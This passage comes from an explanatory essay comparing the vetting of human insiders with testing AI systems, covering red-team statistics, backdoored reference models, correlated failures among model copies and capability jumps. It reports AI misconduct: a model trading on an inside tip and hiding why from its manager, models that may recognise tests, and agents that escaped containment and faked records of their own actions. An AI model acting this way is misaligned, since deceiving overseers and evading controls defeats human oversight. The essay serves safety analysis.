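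But comparing their safety case with British guidance on human insiders did help them find gaps. They had not considered whether the AI might influence employees, or help a dishonest employee or an outsider get into the company's systems. Human and AI insiders may work together, so vetting people remains part of making AI safe. Delaney and colleagues count a developer's vetting of its own staff as evidence in a safety case, though they warn that even the best personnel security can miss foreign agents.

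### What makes an AI system easier to judge

An investigator can interview an applicant for a few hours and telephone some old neighbours, but a developer can put an AI system through thousands of situations in a day, changing one detail at a time to find out which ones make it misbehave. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that AI systems will soon go through far more behavioural testing than people do, even for the posts where trust matters most.

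Developers can also separate the effects of selection from those of control. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, proposes running the same tests with a safeguard on and then off, to see how much harm the safeguard prevents. The US Air Force could not safely remove the second key from its launch centres to find out what officers would do alone, but a developer can run a similar test on a model if the test environment really is sealed.

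Developers can also check how well their tests work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends trying each test on a reference model that is known to be able to do the harmful thing. If the test usually flags that model and rarely flags a sound one, a clean result is some evidence that a model is sound. Researchers have already trained models that turn malicious after a certain date, and these could serve as reference models. An intelligence agency can't check its polygraph this way, because it can't hire known traitors to try it on. The weakness of the method is that a fault built in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

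Another advantage is that copies of a model start out identical, so a developer who tests one learns about all the others, whereas a hospital has to judge each trainee doctor separately. Developers can also examine a model's inner workings, which nobody can do much of with a candidate for high office. Carlsmith points out that current models are still hard to understand from the inside, so for now this is a smaller advantage than being able to test them so often.

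If a test reveals a fault, a developer can retrain the model, whereas an employer can only coach, move or dismiss the employee. But retraining doesn't always last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined an extra training stage, added before the usual final one, that is meant to give models good motives. The stage helped in favourable conditions, but its effects carried over unevenly to behaviour that researchers couldn't demonstrate in the training material, and a small amount of conflicting training material later could override them. The experiments covered only a few model families and mainly one simple setting, so other methods may last better.

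A developer can also keep training a model while people use it, correcting errors as they appear. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on this continued training to keep the error rate steady, but only for low-stakes work. If a single error could be catastrophic, the developer may have no chance to learn from it.

### What makes it harder

A vetter can examine decades of a 40-year-old applicant's life and draw on experience with many people of the same age. A new AI model has no past, and there have been too few advanced models for anyone to say what share of similar ones go wrong in their second year. But a developer can keep everything a model writes and does, so the model's record, though short, can be far more complete than a person's. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could keep a register of wrongdoing by AI systems,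 somewhat like a criminal record.

Punishment may not deter an AI system. Martin and Mercer describe a test in which a model received an inside tip about a company's shares. Its instructions suggested that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip anyway and hid the reason from its manager. Most people would see that they should obey management to keep their jobs, but Martin and Mercer say this isn't obvious to a model. They list decommissioning as the AI equivalent of a disciplinary sanction. But decommissioning can only deter a system that is inclined to avoid it, and such a system would also have a reason to hide its misconduct. The fear of losing office seems to have kept some Brazilian mayors honest, but for these reasons such precedents are weak guides to AI.

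People on probation also behave better than usual, but an AI model can face thousands of separate tests, far more than a person does, and might learn to recognise them.

Another difficulty is that developers replace their models every few months. People change too, and most known American spies seem to have become disloyal after they joined, but an official still has the same brain after passing a review. Barrett and colleagues therefore limit their safety claims to one version of the model, with specific surrounding software and permissions. After any change, the system may suggest code but not add it to the product until it has passed the checks again. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may check an upgrade less carefully than the original.

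Versions make changes easier to manage in one respect, because the developer knows exactly when the model changed and can keep using the old one if the new one looks worse. Nobody could do that with a Supreme Court justice whose views were drifting. But an old model can still behave differently if its instructions or tools change.

Copies of a model are convenient to test, but they can also all fail at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to leak its secrets. It should expect one leaker and will almost never have more than five. Now suppose it runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes it leak. The expected number of leakers is still one, but there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that none of the copies will leak and a one-in-1,000 chance that all of them will.

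The two-person rule is weaker if both "people" are copies of one model. Without evidence that the two fail independently, *R-BED* allows only a range for how often they will fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 times, the range runs from never to once in 1,000 times. Two copies of a model are probably near the top of that range. Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different companies could check one another. This should help, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

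### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a developer gives an AI system 3,000 tasks in which it could misbehave, and it never does. If its true rate of misbehaviour were one in 1,000, the chance of a clean record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. After *n* clean trials, the exact upper limit at that confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect, because the absence of cases doesn't prove that the drug never causes it.

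| Clean trials | Upper limit on the rate | Bad acts this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 1,000 bad acts are an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Whether a company can accept that many depends on the act. It might accept 1,000 misfiled documents, but not 1,000 attempts to switch off a security system.

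A single bad act can be much more informative than a clean result. Kaur compares a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 prompts with one that does so half as often. In a test of 520 prompts, one bad act gives about 26 times as much evidence about which model is being tested as a clean result does. But if the worse model misbehaves once in 100 prompts, the clean result is the stronger evidence. Clean tests are therefore good at ruling out common faults but poor at ruling out rare ones, which tend to matter most when a system has great power.

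The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If the developer wrote only 120 basic scenarios and made 25 versions of each, the model might handle each scenario's versions in much the same way. With a fairly low correlation of 0.1 within each scenario, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to only about 880 independent ones under Kaur's formula. The limit would rise to roughly 0.34 per cent, or 3,400 bad acts in a million tasks. If the model recognises all the trials as tests and behaves well for that reason, they provide even less evidence, because each repeats the same information.

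The limit also holds only if the real tasks resemble the trials. A fault that appears only in situations missing from the trials could affect nearly every real task without causing a single trial to fail. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests from users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But the real requests were mostly ordinary, so this doesn't show how well the test prompts match real attacks.

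Developers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close a model came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that each question would draw a harmful answer, including questions that drew a harmless answer when asked. The highest probabilities rose predictably as they added questions, so they could use a small test to predict the worst case among many more questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method too assumes that the later questions come from the same source as the earlier ones.

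*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the chance of a new kind of failure from the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once. Many one-off failures suggest that there are more kinds to come. If 30 kinds of failure each turned up once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will bring a new kind is about 30 in 3,000, or 1 per cent.

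People who vet other people have no figure like this. An applicant's ten clean years can't be counted as thousands of independent trials, because nobody knows how many chances they had to steal without being caught, or how many thefts went unnoticed. An investigator can't repeat the same temptation 1,000 times, because the applicant would remember the first time. An agency that has cleared 3,000 people and caught none of them spying can't count them as 3,000 clean trials, because some may be spies it hasn't caught. Even an accurate count would describe the group rather than the next applicant.

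The nuclear weapons programme does provide a figure of this kind. It has accumulated 1.6 million person-years without an unauthorised launch, so the rule of three puts the rate below about one per 530,000 person-years. That rate reflects the locks and second keys as well as the people.

### Power that comes with new abilities

The trials so far have tested the system that would receive the power, but power can also come from abilities a system doesn't have yet. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model would rob it if it could break through the bank's security. If the model can't break in, a test may show whether it tries, but not what it would do if it knew it could succeed. A later version might be able to break in, and by then the bank would already be relying on that version's restraint.

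A senator who becomes president gains command of an army but is no more intelligent than before. Her colleagues already know how she reasons and roughly how well she can hide things, so they only have to guess what she will do with her new options. But when a model becomes much more capable, both its options and its way of thinking may change.

The closest human parallel may be choosing an heir who is still a child. When Hadrian chose the young Marcus Aurelius, nobody could know what kind of man he would become. But Hadrian had seen many boys grow up, and Marcus would never be able to outwit the whole Senate.

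Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this problem makes it reckless to build AI much more capable than people. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. Someone could test Bob first by making him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up. A developer could try to convince a model that it had real power, but this would work only if the model wasn't clever enough to see through the trick.

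Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that examining a model's inner workings solves the problem either. A developer would need a theory of how a mind changes as it becomes far more capable, and could not test that theory before having to rely on it. They compare such a theory to Newton's physics, which made very accurate predictions but fails for objects moving at close to the speed of light.

Carlsmith agrees that this is the central difficulty, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes", but he is more hopeful. His example also involves a man named Bob, a best friend who has never had the chance to kill him. Carlsmith is confident that Bob wouldn't do so even if he had the chance. The example shows that people can reasonably trust someone without a direct test. But much of the confidence in Bob comes from knowing how friends usually behave, and there is no such group to compare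 a new AI system with.

Carlsmith thinks the remaining problem would be much easier if developers could make a system follow instructions wherever it is safe to test it, and could be sure it wasn't faking. But he warns that safe tests become harder to find as systems' abilities grow. A model that is very good at hacking or persuasion may have a dangerous option in almost any test, including one meant to find out whether the model would take such an option.

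*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a critical response to the book, disputes that there is a single threshold beyond which any failure is final. It points out that many nuclear reactors have worked and many spaceships have returned safely, and argues that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest such a threshold. If abilities grow gradually, developers can learn from each version's small failures before they build the next. This is a good reason to think that some of what they learn today will apply later. But small failures are informative only if the large ones have similar causes. A system that behaves well only because it could not get away with misbehaving may show no small failures at all, just as a patient candidate for power can pass every trial and misbehave only when nobody can reverse the result.

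Developers can at least avoid increasing a model's abilities and its access at the same time. They could give a more capable model only the access that the old one had, watch how it uses its new abilities, and extend its access later. But limits on access can fail, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when the agents got out of the environment that was supposed to contain them. More cautiously, developers could use today's models, under tight controls, to research how to make later ones safe. The debate-based safety case considers this plausible because such work might still be low-stakes.

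### Too human or not human enough

Some critics think that calling AI systems "insiders" makes software sound like a scheming colleague. Martin and Mercer partly agree. They describe language models as "bullshitters rather than outright liars", because a model neither knows nor cares whether what it writes is true. They say that three of their four examples of possible AI insiders can be explained without any intention to deceive. If a model only makes mistakes, vetting it for loyalty is pointless, and engineers should look for faults instead.

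Pistillo and colleagues avoid this objection by leaving intent out of their definition, but anyone choosing safeguards still needs to know about something like it. A careless clerk and a thief may take the same file out of the building, but only the thief will wait until the guard has gone home. Those choosing safeguards for an AI system therefore need to find out whether its misbehaviour depends on who is watching, and whether it finds another way when someone blocks the first.

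Engineers can test this without deciding whether a model has real intentions. A chess program will take an undefended queen, though hardly anyone thinks the program wants to win. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they learned and sometimes faked records of their own actions, so safeguards against random errors would not have been enough. Behaviour like this makes the "bullshitter" description less reassuring than it was in early 2025. Still, many AI failures are ordinary mistakes, and ordinary software testing finds those better than any method borrowed from vetting.

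Other critics think the comparison makes AI look too familiar. Vetters take much for granted about a candidate because both are human. If someone applying to join a missile crew seems calm, honest and kind to colleagues, the commander assumes without asking that the applicant would be horrified by killing a million people. A model could meet all the commander's criteria yet have none of the qualities that nobody thought to check. Barrett and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model might find strategies no person would think of, or try so many options that it could succeed without understanding what it was doing.

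Personality tests have the same weakness. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour in people. Researchers have also given personality tests to AI models, with patchy results, and a model's answers depend heavily on its instructions. Nobody has shown that even a stable score would predict the same things for a model as for a person.

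In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith replies that an AI system's motives can be strange as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. That is a fair answer to the view that a system must resemble us before we can trust it, but it also means that passing a test designed for people isn't enough. Aldrich Ames passed his polygraphs and betrayed the CIA for years, and the agency survived partly because its other officers were different people. If the agency gave all their jobs to copies of one model, it would need to be much surer of that model than it has ever been of any officer.
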